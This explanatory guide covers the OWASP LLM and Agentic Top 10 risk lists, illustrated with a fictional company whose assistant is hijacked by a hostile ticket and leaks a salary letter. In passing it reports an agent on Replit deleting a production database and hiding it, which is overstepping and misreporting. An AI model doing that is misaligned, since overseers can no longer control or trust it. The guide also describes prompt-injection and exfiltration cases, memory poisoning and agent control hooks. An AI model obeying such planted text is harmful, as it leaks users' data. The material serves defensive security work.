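Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, disputes the emphasis on restriction. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs agency to find and repair its own security gaps, and that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because the agent generates it anew on every run. He would invest in detecting failures quickly and learning from them. His point about advance approval is sound, but a company can set permissions without approving each behaviour in advance. Wexley can't predict every email its assistant might try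 to send, yet it can block all mail to outside addresses with one rule. His self-repair argument applies to agents that maintain software and has little bearing on an assistant that answers questions about pumps.

Improper Output Handling (LLM10) occurs when other software uses the model's output without checking it. If a browser treats the output as code, an attacker's script may run inside a trusted page. If a server does so, the attacker may be able to run commands on it or make it send requests. OWASP distinguishes this risk from Misinformation, where the output is wrong, and from Prompt Injection, which covers input checking. It advises developers to encode output for the place where it will be used, so that a browser displays HTML as text, and to pass output to databases only through parameterised queries.

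This entry fell from fifth place to last, but OWASP widened it to include insecure code written by coding assistants, control characters that can manipulate a command-line window, and chat windows that fetch links automatically. EchoLeak and SearchLeak both got data out through images that the browser fetched automatically. Advait Patel, who created another OWASP tool, told ReversingLabs that the entry dropped "because everything above it got more urgent", not because output handling had become safe.

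### What users and attackers can see: LLM02, LLM08 and LLM09

Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02) covers confidential, regulated or proprietary data that reaches an unauthorised channel. Besides the assistant's answer, the 2026 text counts tool call arguments, reasoning traces, retrieved chunks, logs and embeddings as channels. Response time can also reveal, for example, whether someone else recently asked the same question and the system had stored the answer. OWASP wants developers to apply the same classification and redaction rules to all these channels. It also recommends least privilege for data sources and arranges its mitigations in tiers so that a team can introduce them gradually.

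At Wexley, this would mean checking where data goes besides the chat window. If the application writes every retrieved chunk to a debugging log, then when it answered Tom's question it also copied a salary letter into a file that the whole development team may be able to open. Removing the letter from Tom's answer would not remove it from the log.

Hidden Context Exposure (LLM08) is the new name for System Prompt Leakage. The system prompt is the developer's standing instructions to the model. The entry is now wider and also covers policy text the application retrieves, tool descriptions, and the criteria that guide a workflow. A leak matters for security if it reveals secrets or rules that help an attacker. For instance, an attacker who knew the exact name and arguments of Wexley's email function could write a more effective hostile ticket.

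OWASP tells developers to assume that outsiders will discover the system prompt, to keep passwords and access keys out of it, and never to rely on it alone to decide who may do what. Suppose Wexley's developers had tried to protect the HR files by adding a sentence to the system prompt saying that only HR staff may see them. Tom could still have received the letter, because the model would already have its text and could fail to follow the instruction. The search software has to apply the rule before the letter reaches the model.

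For Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, now LLM09, the previous edition gives the most detail. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* lists five risks:

- weak access controls that expose documents or their embeddings
- leaks between groups of users who share a vector store, and conflicts between sources that contradict each other
- embedding inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs much of the original text from its embedding
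- poisoned data, whether someone planted it deliberately or not
- unwanted changes in the model's behaviour when it answers from retrieved text

OWASP's example of the last of these is a model that becomes less sympathetic to a user worried about student debt, which is more a quality problem than a security one. The other four apply directly to a company like Wexley. Embedding inversion is the easiest to overlook because an embedding looks like a harmless list of numbers, so a team might protect its vector store less carefully than the source documents.

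OWASP mainly recommends a permission-aware store with strict partitions between user groups. It also tells developers to accept data only from trusted and verified sources, audit the collection for hidden text, review material that combines several sources, label documents by sensitivity, and keep retrieval logs that nobody can alter. Wexley cannot follow the advice on trusted sources literally, because its ticket form exists to collect text from strangers.

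OWASP's 2025 advice recommends countering instructions hidden in a CV as white text with a text extraction tool that ignores formatting and detects hidden content. The tool has to look for hidden text before it discards the formatting that reveals it.

The 2026 edition extends the entry beyond document search to agent memory and to caches that reuse an earlier answer when a new question is similar. It also separates the entry more clearly from prompt injection. The attacks the entry covers exploit how similarity search works, and according to Respan many succeed even if the retrieved text contains no instructions.

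Eric found that six of the ten entries (LLM01, LLM02, LLM03, LLM08, LLM09 and LLM10) rely mainly on least privilege, authorisation outside the model, and checks at the point where output is used. He found that these controls do little about a compromised model or a poisoned dataset, which persist across requests and need checks on where they came from.

### One incident under several entries

According to Eric, OWASP's diagram of the list arranges the entries in rings, with ways into an application on the outside and three kinds of harm at the centre. Between them are LLM03, LLM08, LLM09 and LLM10, which can turn a small failure into a serious one. An entry can belong to more than one ring. For example, a compromised tool may be both where an attack starts and what makes it worse.

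The hostile ticket at Wexley falls under at least three entries. The planted lines are Prompt Injection (LLM01), the email sent to an outside address without confirmation is Excessive Agency (LLM03), and the leak of confidential material is Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02). Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05) arguably applies too, since OWASP extends that entry to data an application retrieves, and the attacker got a harmful document into the index. If the attack had leaked the data through an image URL, as in EchoLeak, Improper Output Handling (LLM10) would also apply.

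Tom's salary letter belongs under LLM09, because the search ignored the HR system's permissions, and under LLM02, because he saw confidential data. LLM01 doesn't apply, since nobody injected anything. LLM09 describes the fault better than LLM03, which an auditor might want to add because the ingestion account could open every file. That account passed more access on to the index than it should have, but the model took no action with it.

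The two failures share only one entry, LLM02 (Sensitive Information Disclosure), which describes their outcome. If a company recorded a single category for each incident and chose it by the harm done, it would file both under LLM02 and have no record of prompt injection.

### How OWASP ranked the entries in 2026

OWASP based every earlier edition on the judgement of practitioners. For 2026 it also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. The project built classifiers to read the records, and 6,639 of them (86%) had enough detail to sort. Steve Wilson, the project's founder and co-chair, told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence the decision.

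The vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. In its simplest form, such a weighting looks like this:

score = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents

A category can rank first with little support from the incident data. Suppose, as an invented example, that voter and incident scores both run from 0 to 1. A category with a voter score of 0.9 and an incident score of 0.1 gets 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70. Another, with scores of 0.6 and 0.8, gets 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65 and ranks lower, although it has far more recorded incidents.

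Prompt injection would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, so its first place reflects what practitioners believe and is not an empirical finding, even though the ranking also used 7,714 incidents. Practitioners' beliefs are a reasonable basis for a ranking, and the project leaders favoured them so that one unusual year of incidents could not override the considered view of hundreds of people.

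Voters, by contrast, ranked misinformation near the bottom, although it ranked near the top in the incident record. This was the widest disagreement on the list, and misinformation ended up seventh. Invicti suggests that many teams still judge the risk by how people used language models in the past. A wrong answer in a chat window may mislead only its reader, but an agent may pass a wrong answer to other software that acts on it.

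Accounts differ on which entry showed the closest agreement between the vote and the incidents. Michael Bargury of Zenity, which supports the project, says in the list's press release (OWASP, 2026) that the agreement was clearest on Excessive Agency. Respan reports that OWASP is most confident in its ranking of Sensitive Information Disclosure, because the vote and the incidents agreed there. The data support both entries better than the one ranked above them.

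### Why prompt injection has so few recorded incidents

The 2026 document, as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, attributes the low count to good defences: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." The public count therefore understates the risk. Patel also told ReversingLabs that the low count is a sign that the defences are working.

"Low" here means low relative to other categories. Prompt injection ranked eleventh or lower, so OWASP must have sorted the incidents into more than ten categories. If each incident went into only one category, prompt injection could have accounted for up to 603 of the 6,639 incidents, because ten other categories had at least as many.

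Statements from some of the project's own people make the explanation harder to accept. Wilson now considers prompt injection as unavoidable as death and taxes, and he thinks attackers are improving faster than models are learning to detect them. Poireault reported that Ariel Fogel, the OWASP contributor who spoke in June, called it an "unresolved problem". Cato's three attacks on Copilot also got past all of Microsoft's injection defences. The explanation can still be true if "defences" means limits on what a model can do after an injection succeeds, so that the injection causes nothing worth reporting. Even then, it would apply mainly to mature teams, because companies with weak controls should still be having incidents.

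Records of blocked attempts would test this explanation. If defences are responsible, companies should be logging many attacks and few successes, and a larger share of attacks should succeed at companies with weaker controls. A public incident database contains neither figure. If the logs showed few attempts, the simplest explanation would be that criminals do not use the technique much yet, and that practitioners rank it higher than its present harm warrants.

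Under-reporting is a plausible alternative explanation. Vulnerability databases mostly describe flaws in products, so an attack on an assistant that a company built for itself may never appear there. The company may not even notice the attack, since chains like EchoLeak leave customers few traces. Under-reporting affects every category, but probably not equally. People can often discover that an answer they received was wrong, while an employee whose assistant has leaked a file may see nothing unusual. That difference would help explain the list's two large disagreements, the low count for injection and the high count for misinformation. Investigators could measure under-reporting of injections by examining the logs of a random sample of companies and comparing the injections they find with those the companies reported.

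Suppliers may also repair hosted services without telling anyone, for instance when their own staff find the flaw. Microsoft gave the Copilot flaws public identification numbers, but other suppliers may be less open. Comparing their internal repair records with their public notices would show how many repairs went undisclosed.

The explanation with the most direct support is that people file incidents by outcome. Microsoft's public record of SearchLeak is titled "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability". A classifier that went by this title would choose LLM02, although the attack depended on an injected prompt. OWASP's definitions also encourage classification by outcome, because Excessive Agency applies regardless of what made the model misbehave. If an agent deletes files after reading a hostile web page, the incident clearly fits LLM03, and the injection may never be counted.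 The 1,075 records that OWASP could not classify may add to the problem, since the record of a leak whose cause nobody established contains little detail.

This explanation is also the easiest to test. Two people could independently read a random sample of the 6,639 incidents and record the cause and the outcome of each in separate fields, allowing more than one label. If prompt injection rose sharply when they counted causes, the way the incidents were first labelled would explain much of the gap. The public index *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* has more than 7,000 entries, already matched to several frameworks, and could provide a similar sample. However, relabelling would not recover unreported attacks, so a small rise would leave the other explanations open.

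The explanations may all be partly true. OWASP chose the only one in which the low count reflects well on defences, but the published figures do not support it more than the others. A company that takes the count as evidence that ordinary precautions work would be relying on the least tested explanation.

### What the list does not provide

OWASP describes its documents as awareness and guidance. It is not a regulator, and the list is not a standard that an application can meet or fail. Respan notes that auditors and corporate buyers often treat the list as a baseline anyway. A supplier's claim that its product is "OWASP Top 10 compliant" therefore means little unless the supplier also says which controls it has and how it tested them. OWASP publishes a separate document, the Application Security Verification Standard, for checking specific controls.

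Security teams use the list as a checklist of topics to cover, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, but it isn't a test plan, because a tester can't work out from an entry's name what to try or which result counts as a pass. Respan advises teams to name the feature that makes each risk possible, such as the search index for LLM09, and to sort the tests by the access they need. A tester who can only chat with Wexley's assistant might get it to reveal a salary letter, but couldn't establish whether someone had tampered with the model before Wexley installed it. The test report should then mark Supply Chain as untested, because leaving it out could look like a pass.

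The ranks are also a poor measure of risk for any one company, because they combine votes and incidents from organisations with very different applications. For Wexley, the most dangerous failure may be the false wiki page that overstates the W40's safe working pressure. This harm falls under Misinformation, which ranks seventh, but an engineer who trusted the answer could burst a pump. A company without physical products might worry more about its customer records. Eric draws a similar lesson from OWASP's diagram, which shows attacks moving inwards and defence working outwards from the centre. A team should first decide which harm it could least withstand, then work back through the entries that could lead to that harm.

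## The OWASP agentic list, its companion documents and other frameworks

The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications describes risks in software that lets a model act, for example by sending email, changing records or running code. OWASP published it on 9 December 2025, although its title says 2026. The risks are numbered ASI01 to ASI10. ASI stands for Agentic Security Initiative, the group inside the GenAI Security Project that wrote the list. More than 100 researchers and practitioners contributed, according to OWASP (2025).

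### When a model becomes an actor

Which of the two lists applies depends on what the model can do. Respan explains that the LLM list covers a model that is a component of an application. The agentic list applies when the model is an actor, with tools it can call, memory it carries between sessions and effects on other systems. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, by Mend.io, which sells software-security tools, draws this boundary with three questions about every AI component: whether it can call tools or other systems, whether it keeps anything between sessions, and what it can write to and what lies downstream of that.

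Suppose Wexley had first built its assistant without the email function. For each question, ordinary code would run one search and pass the chunks to the model, which would write an answer for Priya to read on her screen. The answer might be wrong, or might contain an image address that leaked data, but the model could not take any other action.

Adding the email function makes the application agentic by OWASP's definition. The same model now has the authority to decide whether to send a message, to whom and with what contents, and the message leaves from Priya's account before she has read it. A10 Networks, a network-security vendor, draws the same distinction because an attacker who controls an agent gains its credentials and permissions.

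The LLM list still applies after the change. Tom would receive his colleague's salary letter with or without an email function. Many real incidents fall on the boundary between the two lists, and Respan reports that OWASP advises reading both. EchoLeak is one example. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), the launch statement by three of the project's leaders, uses it to illustrate ASI01, yet Copilot sent no email and the data left through an image. A team that consulted the agentic list only for assistants with a "send" function would have missed that entry.

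### The ten entries

*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck by the list's chair, defines each entry and gives an example. The terms MCP (Model Context Protocol) and A2A (Agent2Agent) recur in this material. MCP is a common way of connecting agents to tools, and A2A is a protocol for messages between agents.

| ID | Entry | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | Planted text replaces the agent's task with the attacker's | A hidden instruction in an email thread turns a summary into a leak |
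| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses permitted tools to do harm | A clean-up tool deletes valid records |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent gains or passes on more access than its task needs | A powerful access token reaches a less trusted agent |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The agent loads a malicious or altered tool, prompt or agent while running | Output from a GitHub tool suggests unwanted follow-up actions |
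| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | Auto-GPT runs a script because a web page told it to |
| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | False or hostile content shapes later tasks | Text planted in Gemini's long-term memory |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges, alters or replays messages between agents | A fake agent copies a real one's description and receives its messages |
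| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | One error spreads through connected agents | A false alarm makes defence agents shut down a healthy network |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person approves something harmful because the agent seems reliable | A finance worker approves a fraudulent payment that the agent called verified |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | A compromised or misaligned agent departs from its purpose | An agent on the coding platform Replit deletes a production database and hides it |

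The deck still uses two names from the release candidate, "Agent Behavior Hijack" for ASI01 and "Memory & Context Injection" for ASI06. Other material may use them too.

The OWASP agentic list is best read as a mixture of recorded failures, laboratory attacks and informed expectation, and the entries about groups of agents rely most on expectation. Sotiropoulos and colleagues overstate the evidence when they call the risks "the lived experience of the first generation of agentic adopters". In their statement, they cite an incident for each of six entries but none for ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 or ASI09. The Replit deletion happened to a working system, but EchoLeak, one of the six, was a demonstration by researchers.

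Few applications need to address all ten entries. Sotiropoulos suggests which to concentrate on for each type of agent. For a single agent built in-house, like Wexley's, he picks all but ASI04, ASI07 and ASI08. Wexley could also postpone ASI05, since its assistant runs no code. Sotiropoulos's advice on Microsoft 365 Copilot is out of date. He rates the complexity of the risk as low and names only ASI01, ASI06 and ASI09, but in 2026 Cato's researchers broke out of Copilot's code sandbox, which is an ASI05 failure.

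### Goals, tools, identities and memory

Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) is prompt injection against a model that plans its own work. An attacker hides a new goal in a PDF, an email, a retrieved chunk or another agent's output. The agent treats this text as what its user wants, so one planted instruction can change every later step. At Wexley, the hostile ticket replaces "find out what customers say about seals" with "collect confidential material and send it out". The agent's next searches serve the attacker's goal, although each looks like ordinary work.

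Sotiropoulos recommends filtering inputs and using signed goals, which are records of the authorised task that software can check for tampering. A signature can prove that Priya asked about seals but not that the model is still working on her question, so something also has to compare the agent's actions with the goal.

Tool Misuse (ASI02) concerns actions that an agent's permissions allow. In Sotiropoulos's example, a tool accepts commands in everyday language, such as a request to delete old items and provide a summary. An attacker's input makes the agent treat valid records as old. The harm comes from a sequence of calls that are each within policy. The agent deletes the records, then uses its permitted email function to send the summary and the affected data outside the company.

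A check that looks at one call at a time would miss this. When an HR manager uses Wexley's assistant, it is allowed to open a salary letter and to send email, but it should not email a stranger right after opening the letter. The vague command is a separate fault. A function that deletes tickets closed before a given date leaves the model much less to interpret than one that deletes "old" tickets.

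Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03) concerns whose authority an agent uses. Sotiropoulos describes a coding assistant with a powerful GitHub token, a credential that lets software change a company's code repositories. When the assistant hands over a task, the token leaks to a less privileged agent that coordinates the work. An attacker sends that agent a request, and the agent uses the token to delete a private repository or make it public. This is the confused deputy problem that David C described, but here the deputy was also never supposed to have the privilege.

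Agents also make it harder to tell who did what, because many inherit a person's or a system's credentials, as TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* notes. Wexley's mail log would show that Priya sent the stolen files. NHIMG's *AI agent identity abuse exposes the limits of least privilege* therefore advises giving agents identities separate from their users', so that a company can trace an agent's actions and revoke its access without locking out the employee. But if a search assistant's separate identity can read everything, Tom gets the salary letter again. The application has to record both the agent and the person it acts for, and apply that person's access limits.

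Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06) covers content that an agent saves or retrieves and later treats as true, including summaries of old conversations, RAG collections, cached state and stored results from earlier steps. In the Gemini example, an attacker's text entered the assistant's long-term memory and still influenced its answers weeks later. Sotiropoulos observes that companies increasingly adapt agents by giving them memories instead of retraining the model. Anyone whose text the agent reads can then change its behavior while it is in use, whereas such changes once went through a controlled training process.

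The false wiki page about the W40's working pressure belongs here and also under LLM05, LLM07 and LLM09 on the other list. It is the clearest example of the overlap between the two lists, since Wexley would fix the problem the same way under any identifier.

### Least agency

The agentic list introduces the principle of least agency, which Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* summarises as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. ThreatLocker, a security vendor, puts more weight on avoiding autonomy where it adds no value. The principle is meant to prevent Excessive Agency (LLM03).

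Least privilege limits what an account can reach, while least agency also limits which decisions the model makes. Suppose a manager at Wexley wants a weekly email about seal complaints. The assistant could decide when to send it and who should get it, or a scheduled program could request a summary from the model every Friday and mail it to the manager's fixed address. Both designs need permission to send mail, but with the scheduled program, a hostile ticket could only corrupt the summary, not change who receives it.

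The principle doesn't define how much autonomy is the minimum. NHIMG offers a workable way to test permissions, by reducing them in a sandbox and seeing whether the agent can still do its job. If it can, the original access was too broad. A developer could test autonomy similarly, by replacing one of the model's decisions with fixed code and seeing whether users notice any loss.

Restricting agents has drawbacks. An assistant that asks for approval at every step saves little work, and ASI09 describes people who approve whatever a confident agent proposes. HUMAN Security, which sells tools for monitoring automated traffic, says companies that limit their agents without monitoring them can't see where the agents still cause harm.

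### What the companion documents are for

IT Brew's *OWASP expands its LLM guidance beyond 'Top 10'* (2025) describes how the list that began in May 2023 has grown into a large collection of documents. These documents come from more than one project.

*Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations* is the threat taxonomy behind the agentic list. OWASP first released it in February 2025 and updated it in December to match the Top 10. Its threats are numbered T01 to T17. HUMAN Security describes it as intentionally broad, while the Top 10 focuses on risks already causing incidents. A separate guide explains how to use the taxonomy for threat modelling, which means listing, before a system is built, the ways an attacker could harm it.

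The LLM Prompt Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet is a short page for programmers that describes attack types and defences and provides sample code. It is useful when writing an application, but the sample code is a starting point and does not make a prompt safe.

The AI Exchange covers the security of AI in general, including systems with no language model. Rob van der Veer, who founded it in 2022, also works on ISO standards for AI security and European standards for the EU AI Act, according to OWASP's *AI Security Overview*. In March 2025 OWASP gave both the AI Exchange and the GenAI Security Project "flagship" status. The Exchange is the better starting point for a company that also runs other kinds of AI, such as a fraud-detection model.

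OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) rates the severity of individual flaws. It builds on CVSS and adds factors specific to agents, such as autonomy and access to tools. Two assistants with the same injection flaw can therefore receive different scores if only one can send email.

The GenAI Security Project lists 21 data security risks, DSGAI01 to DSGAI21. According to OWASP's *GenAI Data Security Initiative*, each entry describes an attack, the capabilities the attacker needs, the impact and tiered mitigations. Each entry also shows whether a mitigation applies to companies that buy an application, build one, or both. An older companion guide, from February 2025, covers implementation, including encryption, data minimisation and access control.

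### The Agent Control Standard

The Agent Control Standard (ACS) is a specification for software that can stop an agent's action before it takes effect. Its creators released version 0.1.0 on 27 May 2026, and OWASP announced the standard's donation to the GenAI Security Project on 2 September.

The standard relies on hooks, points at which the agent's software pauses and sends details of an action to a separate program for checking. Suppose the hostile ticket has made Wexley's model request to send an email to an outside address. The agent platform would trigger a hook and pass the request to a "Guardian Agent", which checks it against the company's policy. In the version described at the Agent Control Standard's launch, the Guardian Agent can allow, deny or modify the request. Fogel (2026), in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, adds the options of asking about the action or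 deferring it. He also lists hooks for reading and writing memory, retrieving knowledge and starting another agent.

This design depends on when the hook runs. OWASP also hosts a similar specification, AOS, in which the hook for a tool call runs after the software extracts the arguments and before it calls the tool. The policy can therefore examine the actual address on Wexley's email before anything leaves the company.

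ACS has two other layers. "Trace" records the agent's decisions in formats that security-monitoring systems already accept. "Inspect" keeps a live inventory of the models, tools, memory stores and knowledge sources in use, because an agent can start using new ones while it runs. A simple deployment implements a small mandatory core and adds layers if it needs them.

ACS standardises the connection between an agent and its controls but leaves the policy to the company. Wexley would still have to write the rule against outside addresses and decide what evaluates it. If the Guardian Agent were another language model, hostile text in the email could influence it too, which would not happen with a fixed comparison against a list of permitted domains.

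According to a copy of the Agent Control Standard (ACS) code repository, version 0.1 is a public preview, and a sample Guardian Agent is planned for version 1. Extensions to MCP and A2A that support "deny" and "modify" are planned for version 3, along with a sample agent that obeys those verdicts. Individual vendors can implement blocking sooner, and many agent frameworks already have hooks. A buyer should therefore ask a supplier that advertises ACS support which hooks it implements, and ask for a demonstration that a denied call fails.

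The name is also confusing because Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, a separate specification within Microsoft's own toolkit, has the same initials and a similar purpose. The news site Forkast also counts NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative and the Agentic AI Foundation among the bodies writing rules for agents without formal coordination. A company that adopts any of these now should expect to revise its work.

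### Mapping the lists to other frameworks

Appendix A of the 2026 LLM list relates each of the list's ten entries to other frameworks. SC Media counts nine frameworks and calls them external. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* names eight, including OWASP's own agentic and data security lists. The other six are MITRE's ATLAS, ATT&CK and CWE, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and Generative AI Profile, and the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix.

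These frameworks have different purposes. MITRE, a US nonprofit research organisation, publishes ATT&CK as the counterpart of ATLAS for conventional computer systems, while CWE classifies weaknesses in software. NIST, the US standards institute, wrote its Risk Management Framework for organisations and divides the work into four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage). The Generative AI Profile applies that framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. The online guide *Framework Mapping and Comparison* similarly distinguishes ATLAS, which describes how adversaries operate, from NIST's framework, which describes how to build an organisation that manages the risk. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes a matrix of controls that a company can adopt and an assessor can check.

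For the hostile ticket, ATLAS would help Wexley's security team describe the attacker's steps. NIST's framework would lead managers to decide who owns the risk, how to measure it and whether to accept what remains. An auditor could use the controls matrix to ask whether Wexley restricts the assistant's access and has evidence that the restriction works.

A mapping relates two entries, but satisfying one doesn't necessarily satisfy the other. If Appendix A maps LLM01 to a control, Wexley could have that control in place and still have an assistant that follows instructions contained in tickets.

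OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) is a larger mapping of 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to 25 frameworks, including ISO standards and the EU AI Act. Users need to check which editions of the lists it uses, because the version reproduced in PkgStats' *GenAI Security Crosswalk* maps the 2025 LLM list, with its old numbering.

### Which document to open

Teams don't need to read the whole collection before starting. They can use Mend.io's three questions to check whether the agentic list applies, then choose which documents to read based on their task.

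| Task | Open first | Then | At Wexley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling threats | The agentic threat taxonomy and its modelling guide | MITRE ATLAS, for attackers' techniques | Trace every route from a ticket to the email function |
| Designing | The mitigations in both Top 10s | The data security guide and the cheat sheet | Decide whether the model may send email or only draft it |
| Verifying | OWASP's AI Testing Guide | The GenAI Red Teaming Guide, and the Application Security Verification Standard for ordinary software controls | File a harmless test ticket and check whether any email leaves |
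| Scoring a flaw | CVSS, which suppliers and databases already use | AIVSS, for the effect of autonomy and tools | Record the score and the assumptions behind it |
| Reporting to an auditor | The framework the auditor uses | Appendix A or the Crosswalk | Link each finding to a control and attach the test result |

According to Respan, the AI Testing Guide provides methods for testing an AI system's reliability, fairness and privacy as well as its security. The Red Teaming Guide focuses on simulated attacks and divides them into phases for the model, the implementation, the whole system and its operation. Tests of the whole system matter most for Wexley, because the salary letter leak began in the search, not the model.

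### Overlap and vendor influence

OWASP has arguably produced too many overlapping lists. There is also a Top 10 for MCP, and the need for a Crosswalk is a sign of the burden. Akto's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* acknowledges that the lists overlap and that none is a complete checklist. A small company could spend weeks assigning identifiers to faults it already knows how to fix.

The case for a separate agentic list rests on risks that arise between systems. Lakera's *The Progressive Breach Model Behind the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* distinguishes influencing what a model says from influencing what it does with real credentials. The argument is convincing for ASI03, ASI07 and ASI08, because the LLM list has no entry devoted to leaked delegation, forged messages between agents or failures that spread from one agent to another. It is weaker for ASI01, which largely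 restates prompt injection as its effect on an agent's plan. Separate lists also let OWASP revise its advice on agents without renumbering the LLM list again. On balance, the division is useful if a team keeps a single risk register and gives each risk as many identifiers as it needs.

Commercial influence is harder to dismiss. Michael Bargury is chief technology officer of Zenity, which sells security for agents. He co-created ACS, co-leads AIVSS and sits on the agentic list's review board. Rock Lambros, Zenity's director of AI standards, helps coordinate ACS and co-led the 2026 LLM list. Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, helped found ACS and sells runtime guardrails. Vendors also use the lists in their marketing. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* matches each class of threat to the company's product.

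OWASP has some protection against its sponsors' influence. The agentic list's reviewers included people from NIST and the Alan Turing Institute. Banks, regulators and national cyber agencies took part in the consultation. ACS has an open licence, and a common interface could make it easier for customers to change suppliers. But the sponsors still have an interest in which problems get attention and which remedies seem necessary.

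The advice itself is a better guide to where caution is needed. Wexley can remove unnecessary tools and narrow permissions immediately, without buying a product, and the Australian Signals Directorate, a government agency with nothing to sell, independently warns that every component of an agent widens the attack surface. The recommendations for "intent firewalls" and guardian software correspond closely to what the contributors' companies sell, so Wexley should ask for test results before paying for either.

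## Making retrieval respect each user's permissions

Tom received a colleague's salary letter because Wexley's search ranked chunks only by similarity. Many company systems start out this way, according to *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing AI inside enterprises. Permission-aware retrieval also requires the user's identity and a record of who may read each chunk, and developers can lose either one at several points.

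### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program tricked into misusing its own authority. In the textbook case, a compiler has permission to write to a billing file so that it can record charges. A user who cannot open that file tells the compiler to save its debugging output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrites the bills. This works because the operating system checks only the compiler's permission to write there, not the user's.

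Wexley's search is in the same position. The ingestion software reads the HR system through a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person, and this one can open every file. By the time Tom asks about pay, the software has already copied the letters from the HR system, and the application queries the vector store without identifying him. Tom didn't trick anyone, but an employee who worked out what was happening could ask for salary letters by name. The fault is visible in the HR system's access log, which shows the service account opening every file during ingestion but has no entry for Tom, although he has just read a summary of a letter.

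The index has to contain the letters for HR staff to find them, so narrowing the ingestion account's access would not solve this. The application has to send the user's identity with every search and take that identity from the login session. It should not accept a name that the model writes into a tool call, because malicious instructions in a ticket could make the model write another user's name.

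### Other ways to lose permissions

In the HR system, each letter has an access control list (ACL), which names the people and groups who may open it. Chunking can separate the text from this list. If the software attaches the ACL only to a letter's first chunk, a search that treats chunks without an ACL as public will show Tom the second page but not the first. *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) assigns permissions to whole documents, each of which may have many embeddings, so every chunk has the same readers as its document. A search should also withhold any chunk without an ACL, so that a labelling mistake causes missing answers, which are less harmful than leaked ones.

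Copied permissions also go out of date. If an HR officer moves to the sales team, the HR system may remove her access that day, but the index still lists her as a reader until it is refreshed. A typical symptom is an answer that quotes a document whose link returns "access denied". Developers can reduce the delay by storing group names with each chunk and looking up the user's groups at search time. The search then reflects her job change, but changes to the document's own ACL still have to reach the index.

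The risk is greater when several organisations use one system. Suppose Wexley offers its assistant to its distributors. Each distributor is then a tenant, meaning a customer whose data is stored alongside other customers' data. If all the tenants share an index, every query must filter by tenant. A new export feature or debugging tool that lacks the filter will search everyone's documents, and a distributor may see a rival's prices in an answer. If each tenant has its own index and credentials, the same mistake would normally produce an error or an empty result.

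An answer cache, which reuses a finished answer when a similar question arrives, can bypass a correct permission filter. If an HR manager asks about this spring's pay decisions and an employee without access to the pay files asks a similar question an hour later, the employee may get the manager's answer. The application doesn't run a new search, so it never checks the employee's permissions. The answer arrives unusually fast and cites files the employee can't open. Developers can prevent this by reusing an answer only for people with the same permissions and discarding it when those permissions change, though the cache will then save less work.

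Some developers rely on the model to enforce permissions, with a rule in the system prompt. *ARBITER* (2025) tested a more careful approach, using language models to check requests and answers against the user's role and taking the role into account in the search. The system reached 85% accuracy on a synthetic set of roles, which its developers considered too low for deployment. They used models that a company can run itself, so a larger hosted model might do better. However, a model may refuse a question and then answer it when the user rephrases it, while a rule in ordinary code gives the same decision every time.

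Filtering is impossible when a model has been fine-tuned (trained further) on company documents, because its answers no longer come from separate chunks that software can check. In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) therefore propose that users should have access to a fine-tuned model only if they are allowed to read every sensitive document used to train it. Microsoft, where the researchers work, applies a version of this rule in its Copilot Tuning product.

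### Where to check permissions

The choice of method affects search quality because most large vector stores do not compare a query with every embedding. A common index, HNSW, links each embedding to some of its near neighbours. The search follows these links towards the query and keeps a list of the best candidates found so far. This is fast, but the index is built without regard to users' permissions.

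Filtering before the search limits it to permitted chunks, so forbidden text never leaves the store. This makes it the best default. If the user may read only a small set of chunks, the software can compare the query with all of them. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) reports that this beats HNSW on small groups. With larger sets, removing the forbidden chunks can leave gaps in HNSW's network of links between embeddings. Indexes such as ACORN give each embedding more links, so that a search can still move between the permitted ones.

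Filtering after the search means retrieving the best matches from the whole collection, then discarding those the user isn't allowed to read. It needs only one ordinary index and little code. But forbidden chunks pass through the application before the filter removes them, so they can end up in its logs. The filter may also leave the user with very few results.

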